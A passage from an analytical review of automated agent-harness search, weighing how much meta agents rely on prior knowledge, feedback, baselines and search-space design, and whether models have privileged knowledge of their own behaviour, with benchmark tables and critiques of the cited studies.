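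A plain score can also be informative if it gives partial credit. If it counted the correct steps in the puzzle, the learner could change one step at a time and keep each improvement, and 46 tries would again be enough. Benchmark scores give partial credit, but the parts of a harness interact, so a useful part may not raise the score until another part is in place. This may have happened with the three ideas that first scored poorly in the ARC search.

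### Four causes of a short search

A search can succeed quickly because the meta agent makes good proposals, the feedback is informative, the baseline is low, or the search space is narrow.

With the same meta agent, the chance that a search succeeds can depend heavily on the baseline's score. The designs in the earlier example have a mean score of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. About 16% of them beat a hand-made agent that scores 64%, so 30 tries almost always produce at least one that does. If the hand-made agent scores 72%, only about 0.13% of designs beat it, and 30 tries succeed just 4% of the time.

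Engineers build in a prior when they narrow the search space. Suppose a harness involves ten yes-or-no choices, which allow 1,024 designs, and four of those designs are good. A random pick succeeds one time in 256. If engineers fix six of the choices correctly, only 16 designs remain, including all four good ones, and a random pick succeeds one time in four. If they fix even one choice wrongly, the remaining designs may not include any good ones.

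According to *ADIAS* (2026), searching over all of an agent's code can reach better designs than editing only a document of instructions, but it is much harder to carry out. Gideoni and colleagues found that the search space limited results on a mathematical problem where lower numbers are better. Three search methods all reached 0.3521 with the usual formulation, and all reached 0.3482 after the researchers rewrote it to allow a larger class of functions. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, report a similar pattern in a single run of about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. Early gains were fast, then dozens of ideas brought little progress. Improvement resumed when the researchers widened the range of changes the agent could make, while keeping the same underlying model.

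Each cause predicts different experimental results.

| Main cause | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Good proposals | The first few designs already win. Independent sampling, which hides earlier results from the meta agent, does nearly as well. A less knowledgeable meta agent needs many more tries. |
| Informative feedback | Later designs are better on average than early ones. Hiding or scrambling the results removes most of the gain, and more detailed records shorten the search. |
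| Low baseline | Many different designs win, including simple ones. The lead shrinks when the hand-made agent gets careful tuning or as many model calls. |
| Narrow search space | Random choices within the space also do well, and different search methods reach similar scores. Progress stops early and resumes when the space widens. |

Early wins alone don't show that a search makes good proposals, because a low baseline or a narrow search space can also produce early wins. To separate these causes, an experiment has to change one while holding the others fixed.

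*AHD Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes rules of thumb for hard optimisation problems. The system reached its final score in about 12 to 14 evaluations. In 14 of 15 comparisons, rival methods needed at least twice as many to reach the same score. All the methods had the same target, problem instances and evaluator, so a lower baseline can't explain the difference. But AHD Agent uses a model trained for this work, while its rivals follow fixed workflows. It could need fewer evaluations because it makes better proposals, uses feedback better, or both.

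## What the meta agent knows about code and agents, and where that runs out

A meta agent's prior knowledge comes largely from the code, papers and tutorials in its training data. The format in which it writes its designs partly determines how much of this knowledge a search can use.

### Ordinary code or ready-made parts

Some earlier searches used special formats. GPTSwarm, for example, represents an agent as a graph in which each node calls a model and the connections carry text between nodes. Hu and colleagues object that such formats prevent the search from changing some parts of an agent, such as its tools. They prefer ordinary Python, which can express any agent a computer can run. People can also read and debug the code, and the meta agent can build on existing libraries. Hu and colleagues also argue that models' training in code helps the search.

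Only the argument about training bears on sample efficiency, and Hu and colleagues don't test it directly. OPRO, the only other search method in their main comparison, can change only prompts. Meta Agent Search may have beaten it because Python allows more kinds of design, regardless of how well GPT-4o knows Python. A direct test would have one meta agent write the same kinds of agents in two formats, one familiar and one invented for the experiment.

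General knowledge of code can also mislead a meta agent. Gideoni and colleagues got worse results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the meta agent in Meta Agent Search than with the older GPT-4o. The agents Gemini designed often failed because they tried to draw plots or run code that the target model wrote. Both are normal in Python programs, but neither worked in this setting.

The freedom of code also makes good designs harder to find. *ADIAS* suggests that, on a small budget, useful designs "may be extremely sparse" among the possible edits to a program. One response is to restrict the search to a few kinds of parts. AgentSquare, a system from 2024, builds agents from interchangeable modules in a fixed arrangement. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lets the arrangement vary. Its agents consist of a workflow with optional parts for memory, tool use and planning. The paper argues that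 searches over workflows alone neglect parts that people have already shown to work, so AgentSwift starts with a library of parts from existing agents. It can swap in another part from the library, write a new one, or adjust one after a failure.

Li and colleagues compared these systems using GPT-4o-mini as the target model. Each search could evaluate up to 60 agents. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over three runs.

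| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Meta Agent Search | AgentSquare | AgentSwift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 57.5 | 56.7 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 43.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Maths (MATH) | 55.1 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 49.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Tool use (M3ToolEval) | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.1 | 63.4 |
| Travel planning | 52.3 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
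| Games (PDDL) | 46.3 | 50.9 | 57.7 | 61.4 |

AgentSquare beat Meta Agent Search on all seven benchmarks, and Meta Agent Search scored below the best hand-made agent on four. This second comparison slightly favors the hand-made agents, because it uses the best of nine on each benchmark.

These scores are evidence for a good library of parts at least as much as for a restricted format. AgentSwift also uses a small model to predict how well an agent will do, so it can skip weak candidates. The 220 scored agents used to build that model don't count toward the limit of 60. AgentSwift shares three researchers with AgentSquare, so its team probably knew the modular systems better than the rival ones.

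Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without swaps from the library, the score fell from 80.6 to 73.9 on household tasks and from 62.8 to 58.8 in maths. Without newly written parts, the scores fell to 76.1 and 56.2, so new code mattered more than library swaps in maths but less on household tasks.

*ADIAS* compares formats on five benchmarks where agents act over many steps, but the results give no clear ranking. Each search ran for ten iterations, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both meta agent and target.

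| Method | What it can change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made agent | Nothing | 52.2 |
| SkillOpt | A document of instructions | 20.4 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | A fixed set of harness parts | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | All code | 40.0 |
| Hyperagents | All code, including the meta agent's | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | All code | 78.4 |

The search over a fixed set of parts ranked between two searches over all code. SkillOpt's search space is too narrow for some tasks, because it can write better instructions but can't add a memory to the program. It scored zero on ALFWorld, where an agent must keep track of what it has done, and *ADIAS* attributes this to the missing memory.

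### Starting from an empty archive

In the main experiments, GPT-4o could copy from the code of the hand-made agents in the archive. To find out how much this matters, Hu and colleagues repeated the search on four benchmarks with an empty archive.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Search from an empty archive | Search with hand-made agents in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
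| Maths (MGSM) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 67.5 ± 3.3 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The search beat the best hand-made agent by 8 points in reading and 28 in maths, even when it started from an empty archive. Its other two leads are smaller than their margins of error. GPT-4o evidently didn't need to see the hand-made agents' code to produce a large gain.

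But emptying the archive doesn't remove these designs from GPT-4o's training data. Most of the techniques come from papers published in 2022 and 2023, and the search used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The experiment therefore shows that the meta agent can do without seeing the published designs during the search, but not whether it could do without having learned them in training. It also doesn't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of feedback, because the meta agent still had 30 iterations of scores to learn from in each search. The score of the first design in each run would be better evidence about the prior than the final score.

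In maths, the search scored 14 points higher without the hand-made agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that these ready-made patterns had kept GPT-4o from trying more varied ways of reasoning. This is plausible, since a model tends to imitate examples it has just read. But the error margins in the table only account for the choice of test questions, and results can also vary a lot between searches. In *ADIAS*, three complete searches with Meta-Harness on ALFWorld gave test scores with a standard deviation of 19 points, although the standard deviation was below 4 for the other methods that scored above zero. Hu and colleagues report one result per setting, so the maths gap could come from luck in a single search.

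### How new the discovered agents are

The code of the discovered agents gives some idea of what GPT-4o drew on. The best ARC agent mostly combined techniques from the archive, and so did the "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent" from the science search, which makes 21 model calls. A physics expert, a chemistry expert, a biology expert and a generalist each answer the question. Critics from the three other fields then review each answer, each expert revises its own, and a last call picks the final answer.

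The new agent's expert roles resemble those in the hand-made debate agent, and its instruction to revise is word for word the one in Hu and colleagues' Self-Refine agent. In Self-Refine, the critic states whether the answer is correct, and a "True" ends the loop. The new agent's critics must also state whether the answer is correct, but its code never uses their verdict. GPT-4o almost certainly adapted Self-Refine's code.

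The "Divide and Conquer Agent" splits a question into smaller problems, assigns them to experts and combines the solutions. None of the hand-designed agents did this, but Li and colleagues list splitting a task into subgoals among the established uses of planning. The agent assigns the problems in rotation, so the physics expert always gets the first one, even if it is about chemistry.

The most original of the published examples is the "Verified Multimodal Agent" from the maths search. It prompts GPT-3.5 to create a visual representation of the problem, check it, and then use it to solve the problem step by step. The representation is text, despite the agent's name, and the whole process takes only three model calls. Students are often told to draw a diagram and check it, but no hand-made agent in the archive did either.

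Hu and colleagues picked these agents as illustrations, so the agents may be more inventive than average. Even so, most of their parts were already known. This helps explain why a search can be short, because combinations of known techniques are far fewer than possible programs. For example, ten techniques allow 720 ordered sequences of three without repeats. Thirty tries would cover only 4% of them, so a short search also requires either that many of the sequences work or that the meta agent can tell which ones suit the task.

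### Knowledge that people supply

Some of a search's knowledge comes from the people who set it up. In the circle-packing experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve succeeded more often with expert hints than with a plainer prompt that contained only the task, the required form of the answer and the code that checks it. The hints included the best known sum of radii (2.635), a warning that a regular hexagonal pattern might fail near the edges, and a suggestion to place larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. They also included the name of a software package for adjusting the radii.

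The same hints didn't help two simpler methods. Independent sampling scored 2.632 with the plainer prompt and 2.626 with the hints. The other method, which shows the model a few earlier programs that ran successfully, dropped from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tended to make, and that the simpler methods made different ones. Independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's best result within 1,000 samples when it was given a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres.

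These are mostly single results, so chance may explain some of the differences. But if hints can suit one method better than another, a comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same prompt, because the prompt may have been written to prevent one method's mistakes.

People also decide what a search is able to find. The mathematical problem that Gideoni and colleagues reformulated, mentioned earlier, is a good example. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mix of waves. Both have to stay non-negative beyond some distance from zero. The score is the product of the two distances, and lower is better. The usual formulation considers functions of the form

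f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

Each H is a fixed polynomial, evaluated at √(2π)x, and the search chooses the coefficients α. Every such function is its own Fourier transform, so the two distances are equal.

Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this formulation, and all three automated methods reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to keep the larger ones from causing rounding problems. With these changes, every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The search had improved on the mathematicians' result by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by another 0.0039.

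Restricting the search space can also lower the best score that a search reaches. When Gideoni and colleagues banned circles with a radius above 0.1 from the packing problem, all three methods stopped at 2.514. Good packings reach about 2.64, but they need circles with a radius of up to about 0.13.

In agent design, researchers make similar choices when they decide which tools an agent may use, which model it may call and how often.

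### Comparisons with classical optimizers

Classical optimizers start with very little information about the problem, so they are a useful baseline for measuring the value of a language model's knowledge. Random search chooses settings without using earlier results. Bayesian optimization, which includes SMAC and TPE, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that did well.

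In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) compared such methods with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains. The agent read training logs, proposed new settings and kept them if the validation score improved. The table gives test scores, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The agent's scores and evaluation counts are averages over three runs.

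| Task | Starting settings | Random search | Bayesian optimization | CMA-ES | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images (16 settings) | 84.5 | 85.5 (30) | 84.0 (30) | not tested | 85.2 (8) |
| Judging sentiment (8 settings) | 89.5 | 92.1 (20) | 92.2 (20) | not tested | 92.4 (9) |
| Predicting income (12 settings) | 92.97 | 92.99 (50) | 93.01 (50) | 93.17 (50) | 93.14 (13) |

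The first two rows show accuracy. The income row shows AUC, the percentage chance that the system ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. Li warns that with three runs per method, gaps below about half a point could be noise. By that standard, the agent beat Bayesian optimization on images, and every other comparison in the table is a tie.

The agent saved evaluations, using between a quarter and a half as many as the classical methods. This probably overstates its lead, because the classical methods ran for a fixed number of trials and may have found their best settings well before the end. A fairer comparison would show every method's score after eight or nine evaluations. It would also include the agent's token costs, which matter more when training a model is cheap.

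On the image task, much of the saving came from avoiding bad combinations. The network had less than 15% accuracy with 60% of the random settings, 33% of SMAC's, and none of the agent's roughly 25 proposals. So only about 12 of the 30 random trials gave a working network, not many more than the agent's 8.

The agent's knowledge helped almost immediately, with the first round bringing most of the improvement on all three tasks and on a fourth, in which the agent wrote rules for diagnosing breast cancer. In the sentiment task, the agent saw that training had stopped too early and applied standard remedies, such as a higher learning rate. This raised validation accuracy by about 4 points, and the second round added less than one. In two of the three image runs, the agent settled on the same values for all 16 settings.

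The income task shows how this knowledge can limit the agent. It is the most purely numerical of the tasks, and CMA-ES did best on it with unusual settings, including deeper decision trees than the agent ever chose. Li tried other ways of accepting proposals, three agents in parallel with different instructions, and advice from a second model, OpenAI's Codex, but none of these variants found the settings that CMA-ES did. The difference in score was tiny here, but avoiding unusual settings could lower the score much more on a problem where only those settings work well. Li also can't tell whether the agent reasoned its way to good settings or remembered them, since all the datasets are public.

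Designing a neural network gives a meta agent more freedom than choosing settings. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) used Codex with GPT-5.4 to improve a small network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Each search consisted of about 100 five-minute training runs. One version of the agent could change anything in the training program, while another could change only training settings such as the learning rate. A random search varied the network's layout but kept the training settings fixed.

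The scores below are in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the network predicts, so lower is better. SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a short line of text.

| Data | Starting network | Agent, training settings only | Agent, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| Molecules (SMILES) | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

On English text, most of the gain came from changes to the layout. GPT-5.4's training data presumably covers networks for English more than any other kind, but its lead over random search wasn't statistically significant. With only five agent runs and three random ones, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Still, the agent should have had an advantage, because it could also adjust the training settings and random search couldn't.

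On molecules, the agent clearly beat random search, but it did better when it wasn't allowed to change the network's layout. Wijaya suggests that the starting layout was already close to the best possible for such simple data, so attempts to improve it used up tries. On protein sequences, no method clearly beat another. The agent knew many ways to change a network, but not which kinds of change were worth its limited tries.

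Here too, many of the agent's discoveries were already known, including grouped-query attention, which saves memory, and gated layers, both common in published language models. Wijaya tested 41 of the agent's changes on the other kinds of data and concluded that all of them were universal, because none made the score more than 1% worse. That standard is loose, because the whole improvement on molecules was only 1.7%, so a change could cancel more than half of it and still count as universal.

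### Withholding results from the model

If a meta agent's proposals come entirely from its prior, they should stay the same when it sees fewer results. Li's income task includes such a test. The full agent could analyse training logs and the score on each of five parts of the data, while a simpler version received a single prompt with only the ten best earlier settings and their scores.

One income group in the data is about three times as large as the other, and one of the settings can correct for this. The full agent consistently set it to 3 or 4. In all three runs, the simpler version left it between 1.05 and 1.15, where 1 means no correction. The extra information seems to have changed the proposals, although the simpler version also lacked the full agent's tools. But the simpler version still reached an AUC of 93.03, compared with 93.14 for the full agent, a difference well within Li's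 margin for noise.

Li and colleagues withheld results in a different way. They asked GPT-4o to predict how well various agents would score on a task. Without scored agents as examples, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the real scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a few examples, the correlation rose to 0.77. GPT-4o can write plausible agents, but this evidence suggests it needs some results to predict which will do well.

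The evidence isn't strong, though. The agents came from several benchmarks, so GPT-4o may have learned from the examples which benchmarks were hard rather than which designs were good. The test set was also small. If it was the 10% of the 220 agents that Li and colleagues set aside for testing, it had only 22 agents, and a true correlation as high as 0.4 could still produce a measured value of 0.06.

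A cleaner experiment would shuffle the scores of earlier candidates before the meta agent sees them. If the proposals stayed much the same, they would have to come mainly from the meta agent's prior knowledge. Neither Li nor Li and colleagues tried this.

### Embodied agents and local rules

Much of the material about agents in models' training data concerns answering questions and writing software. Models are probably less familiar with embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. In ALFWorld, a simple example, the agent reads a description of a room and types commands to carry out a household task, such as finding a cup, washing it and putting it on a shelf.

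In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AgentSwift had its largest lead over the hand-made agents on ALFWorld, at 23 points, while Meta Agent Search finished just below the best hand-made agent there. Ready-made parts for memory and planning probably account for some of the difference, since AgentSwift's score dropped most when it couldn't swap in parts from its library.

*ADIAS* also did well on ALFWorld, without a library of parts. Three separate searches produced agents that solved 93% of the test tasks on average, compared with 71% for the paper's hand-designed agent. By the second round, the best candidate had already solved nearly 90% of the 15 validation tasks.

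ADIAS adds to what the meta agent already knows by looking up public information about the benchmark before the search begins, such as its rules, common mistakes and useful techniques. It leaves out any answers to test tasks. The table shows test scores with and without this step.

| Benchmark | With looked-up information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-Bench) | 81.3 | 75.0 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 94.0 | 82.8 |
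| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 91.0 | 61.0 |

On ALFWorld, the meta agent also used more tokens when it searched without looked-up information, 9.1 million instead of 6.3 million. Some of the large drop on TextCraft may be due to chance, since *ADIAS* repeated its searches only on ALFWorld. But all three scores fell, which suggests that the model's own knowledge of these environments was incomplete.

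ALFWorld has been public since 2021, so models' training data may include text about it. It also presents the world entirely in text. A robot that has to interpret camera images and recover from dropped objects would be a much harder test of what a meta agent knows.

Even in text, small rules specific to a task can make a search fail. Gideoni and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's first programs for machine-learning competitions almost never ran without errors, often because the task description left out details of the data. They had to let the model debug each program before they could compare search methods.

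In TextCraft, an agent has to type "get 1 quartz", because "get quartz" doesn't work. When *ADIAS* tested a version of its search without the running list of known problems, the meta agent spent its later rounds reorganising prompts and changing how the agent chose its commands, and never discovered that the commands lacked a number.

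## What models know about themselves

In some searches, the same model is both the meta agent and the target, so it designs a harness for itself. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this partly because an outside model's advice may not match the target's weaknesses. If a model knew its weaknesses before the search began, its first proposals could correct them, and the search could be shorter.

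A meta agent could learn about itself in three ways. It could have read about language models in its training data, it could study records of its own failures, or it could have privileged access to its own tendencies, meaning internal information that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is bad at three-digit multiplication. If the model has received many corrections on such problems, another model could read them and draw the same conclusion. Other models could also learn from the same published text, so only privileged access would make a model better informed about itself than an equally capable outsider with the same documents.

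### Facts from training

Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so any models it describes are earlier ones. Developers can add a few facts about the new model afterwards. Binder and colleagues, for example, think a model that correctly calls itself GPT-4o probably learned this from later training or from its prompt. But researchers can't publish studies of a model's weaknesses until the model exists.

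A model may know more about its predecessors than about itself. In the first Meta Agent Search experiments, GPT-4o designed agents for GPT-3.5, which researchers had already studied extensively. A model's privileged access to itself can't explain those results, because the meta agent and the target were different models.

Old advice may also be wrong for a new model. For example, the 41-call ARC agent had a small lead over other discovered agents on GPT-3.5 but lost it on other models.

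### Evidence for privileged access

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked how it would respond to a prompt, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", then ran the prompt separately to check. They trained Llama 70B on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also repeated this with the two models' roles swapped. The test prompts came from different sets than the training prompts, and the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

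| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a different model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

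Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although this training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, the model's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model internally works out the answer it would give and then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

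This mechanism would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Models also weren't always better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

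A meta agent would need to predict behaviour much longer than a film review. It may take dozens of steps to see whether an agent gives up early or keeps repeating a failed command. Binder and colleagues' models also needed special training before they could predict even one character of their own output well. Before that training, only GPT-4o did better than guessing the most common answer, and only slightly.

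*Looking Inward* has drawn objections. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may simply be bad at imitating each other. Its own experiments, on models without special training, compare a model's stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these judgments tracked the model's own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities, and concludes that the overall evidence for privileged access is mixed.

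Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends the stricter definition, which requires privileged access. That definition is the useful one for harness design, because if a model learns about itself only from evidence that others can read, a more capable outsider could replace it as the meta agent.

### Learning from its own failures

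Self-Harness is a search in which a model revises its own harness after seeing where it failed. The search starts from a short prompt and basic file and command-line tools, and each round has three stages.

The first is called weakness mining. The system runs the current harness on a set of "held-in" tasks and labels each failure with why the checker rejected the result, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the underlying habit. It groups failures only if all three labels match. For example, two runs may both end without a required file, one because the agent never stopped exploring and the other because it deleted the file after a failed edit. These failures need different repairs, so the system groups them separately. It then ranks the groups by size and by how likely a harness change is to help.

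In the proposal stage, the same model receives the ranked groups, the parts of the harness it may edit, behaviour worth preserving, and summaries of earlier attempts. It then writes several different proposals, each of which must be a small change aimed at one cause of failure.

The last stage is regression testing, which checks that an edit doesn't break something that used to work. The system runs each edited harness twice on every held-in task and on every "held-out" task, which is withheld from the proposer. It accepts an edit if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. If several edits pass, it merges them.

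Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on TerminalBench-2, SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) and AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as payment and music apps. The table shows the percentage of held-out attempts that succeeded before and after the search.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
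| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The TerminalBench-2 percentages are based on 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each. MiniMax went from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts, and the other two models each gained 6. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin on MiniMax's gain would be about 21 points, as large as the gain. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts.

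Results on the held-out tasks also helped determine which edits were kept, so some of these gains may be luck. All nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks, but the acceptance rule makes a decline unlikely anyway. The AppWorld results are the most convincing, because that benchmark has 90 held-out tasks and GLM-5's successes rose from 74 to 140 out of 180.

Some of the accepted edits fit a particular model. On TerminalBench-2, MiniMax's harness has instructions to create the required output file early and to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen's has a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged, and GLM-5's has a reminder to make newly installed tools available in later command-line sessions. On AppWorld, however, all three harnesses gained a rule to read every page of results instead of just the first. This is mainly knowledge about AppWorld, and any model using its apps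 would need it.

The gains are evidence that the proposer can learn from observed failures, because it worked from labelled groups of them. Another model could have read the same material, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, so their results aren't evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

### Building a harness from almost nothing

A model that can identify what it needs from a harness might be able to build a good one for itself with little feedback. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models each build a complete harness from a minimal program that scores zero on every benchmark. The models saw only a few example cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall when each model ran its own harness.

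| Task | Opus 4.8 in its own harness | Human-engineered reference |
|---|---|---|
| Software (SWE-Pro) | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| Writing (EQ-Bench3) | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Machine-learning experiments (MLE-bench) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

A strong model can build a working harness for itself, and for some kinds of task that harness matches human-designed ones. But a harness isn't always the best fit for the model that wrote it. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 32.3 on BrowseComp in its own harness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.9 in the same one. On SWE-Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.3 in its own harness, and Gemini scored 33.0 in that harness. Neither comparison separates the fit of the harness from the models' different abilities at the task.

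A second experiment comes closer to measuring fit. The creators revised their harnesses over ten rounds, using feedback from a visible set of tasks. Wu and colleagues then measured the change in score on hidden tasks, once with the creator running the harness and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because both results are changes from a starting score, a general difference in ability matters less.

| Creator | Gain on visible tasks | Held-out gain, run by the creator | Held-out gain, run by Gemini |
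|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.9 | 1.4 | −1.1 |

The revisions raised held-out scores by an average of 3.2 points for the models that wrote them and lowered scores by 2.8 points for Gemini. Wu and colleagues conclude that gains depend strongly on which model runs the harness. But the models that wrote the revisions had ten rounds of execution feedback, and could have learned from it what suited their own runs without any privileged access to their own workings.

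The creators were also poor judges of their own work. Only two of the nine versions they declared final matched their best version on hidden tasks.

### Same model or different model

A harness can fit one model closely even if another model designed it. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build harnesses to help other models repair security flaws. Opus read records of each model's successes and failures on the same flaw and looked for recurring problems. Each model gained most from the harness built for it.

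*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* reports similar tailoring by an outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. One small target model, Ministral 3 8B, had trouble with file-editing tools, so Gemini gave it new ones. Another, Qwen3-Coder, sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. According to the paper, such repairs don't transfer cleanly between models. A well-fitted harness is weak evidence that a model knows itself, because an outside model can produce that fit from records.

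Lbath and colleagues also compared two meta agents for the same target, Gemma-4-31B. Gemma gained 6.5 points when it revised its own harness and 26.7 points when Muse-Glimmer-30B, a different model of about the same size, revised it. Any self-knowledge Gemma had did not make up for Muse-Glimmer's other advantages. Muse-Glimmer may be better at designing harnesses, which would hide a smaller benefit from self-knowledge.

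Separating these effects requires several models that each take both roles. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, come closest. They varied the meta agent and the target independently, with the same starting harness, tasks and prompts. They tested three of the models in every pairing with one another, including each model with itself. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each target solved:

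| Target | No meta agent | Meta agent: Opus 4.6 | Meta agent: Sonnet 4.6 | Meta agent: Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

The three same-model pairs average 64.0%, and the six mixed pairs average 63.5%. Each model makes up a third of the targets and a third of the meta agents in both groups, so differences in general strength cancel out. By the same calculation, same-model pairs score 0.5 points lower than mixed pairs on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and about 1 point higher on SkillsBench, a small collection of varied tasks.

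These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the two larger benchmarks, the margin of error is about 3 points if all runs are independent, so there could still be a real advantage of a point or two. That would matter on MCP-Atlas, where the average gain from a meta agent was between 0.6 and 3.6 points.

An example from Lin and colleagues suggests why the choice of meta agent mattered so little. Opus 4.6 failed a data-processing task because it left out a filtering step. Opus and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote instructions after seeing earlier runs. Both sets contained the same five steps, and Opus solved the task with either one, so neither privileged access nor a stronger meta agent was needed here.

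The experiment covers only simple changes to a harness. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the meta agents could only write instructions for the target to load. On MCP-Atlas, they could also edit the prompt and add to a memory. Writing new control code is harder, and other studies have found larger differences between meta agents. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash led to worse harnesses, even though the savings paid for more iterations. *Beyond Prompts* found that stronger meta agents gave more reliable improvements.

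### An experiment that would settle it

A clean test needs at least two models, A and B, in all four combinations of roles. Gains have to be compared on the same targets, because they vary widely between models. In *HarnessX* (2026), for example, a search raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on ALFWorld by 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 11.2. If s(A, B) is the test score when A designs a harness for B, the average advantage of designing for oneself is

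[s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

Suppose model A scores 50 in its own harness and 54 in one designed by model B, while B scores 70 in A's harness and 74 in its own. B is better both at designing harnesses and at working in them, but the formula gives (50 + 74 − 70 − 54) / 2 = 0, so neither model benefits from designing for itself. Lbath and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Muse-Glimmer includes only two of the four scores.

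The experiment should run twice, once with no test results and once with a fixed set of failure records. Both meta agents should see the same records, with the target's name removed. Privileged access should help most when there are no records to read. If the advantage appears only when the meta agent knows the target's name, it probably comes from facts learned in training. A third model should reword all the instructions before the test, because a model may follow instructions more easily when they are written in its own style.

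Each combination would need repeated searches. In *ADIAS*, the standard deviation of scores across repeated searches was up to about 4 points for most methods. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 14 searches per combination, or 56 in each condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage. A single search per combination would leave a margin of error of about 8 points.

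## How much of the gain comes from abilities the target model already has

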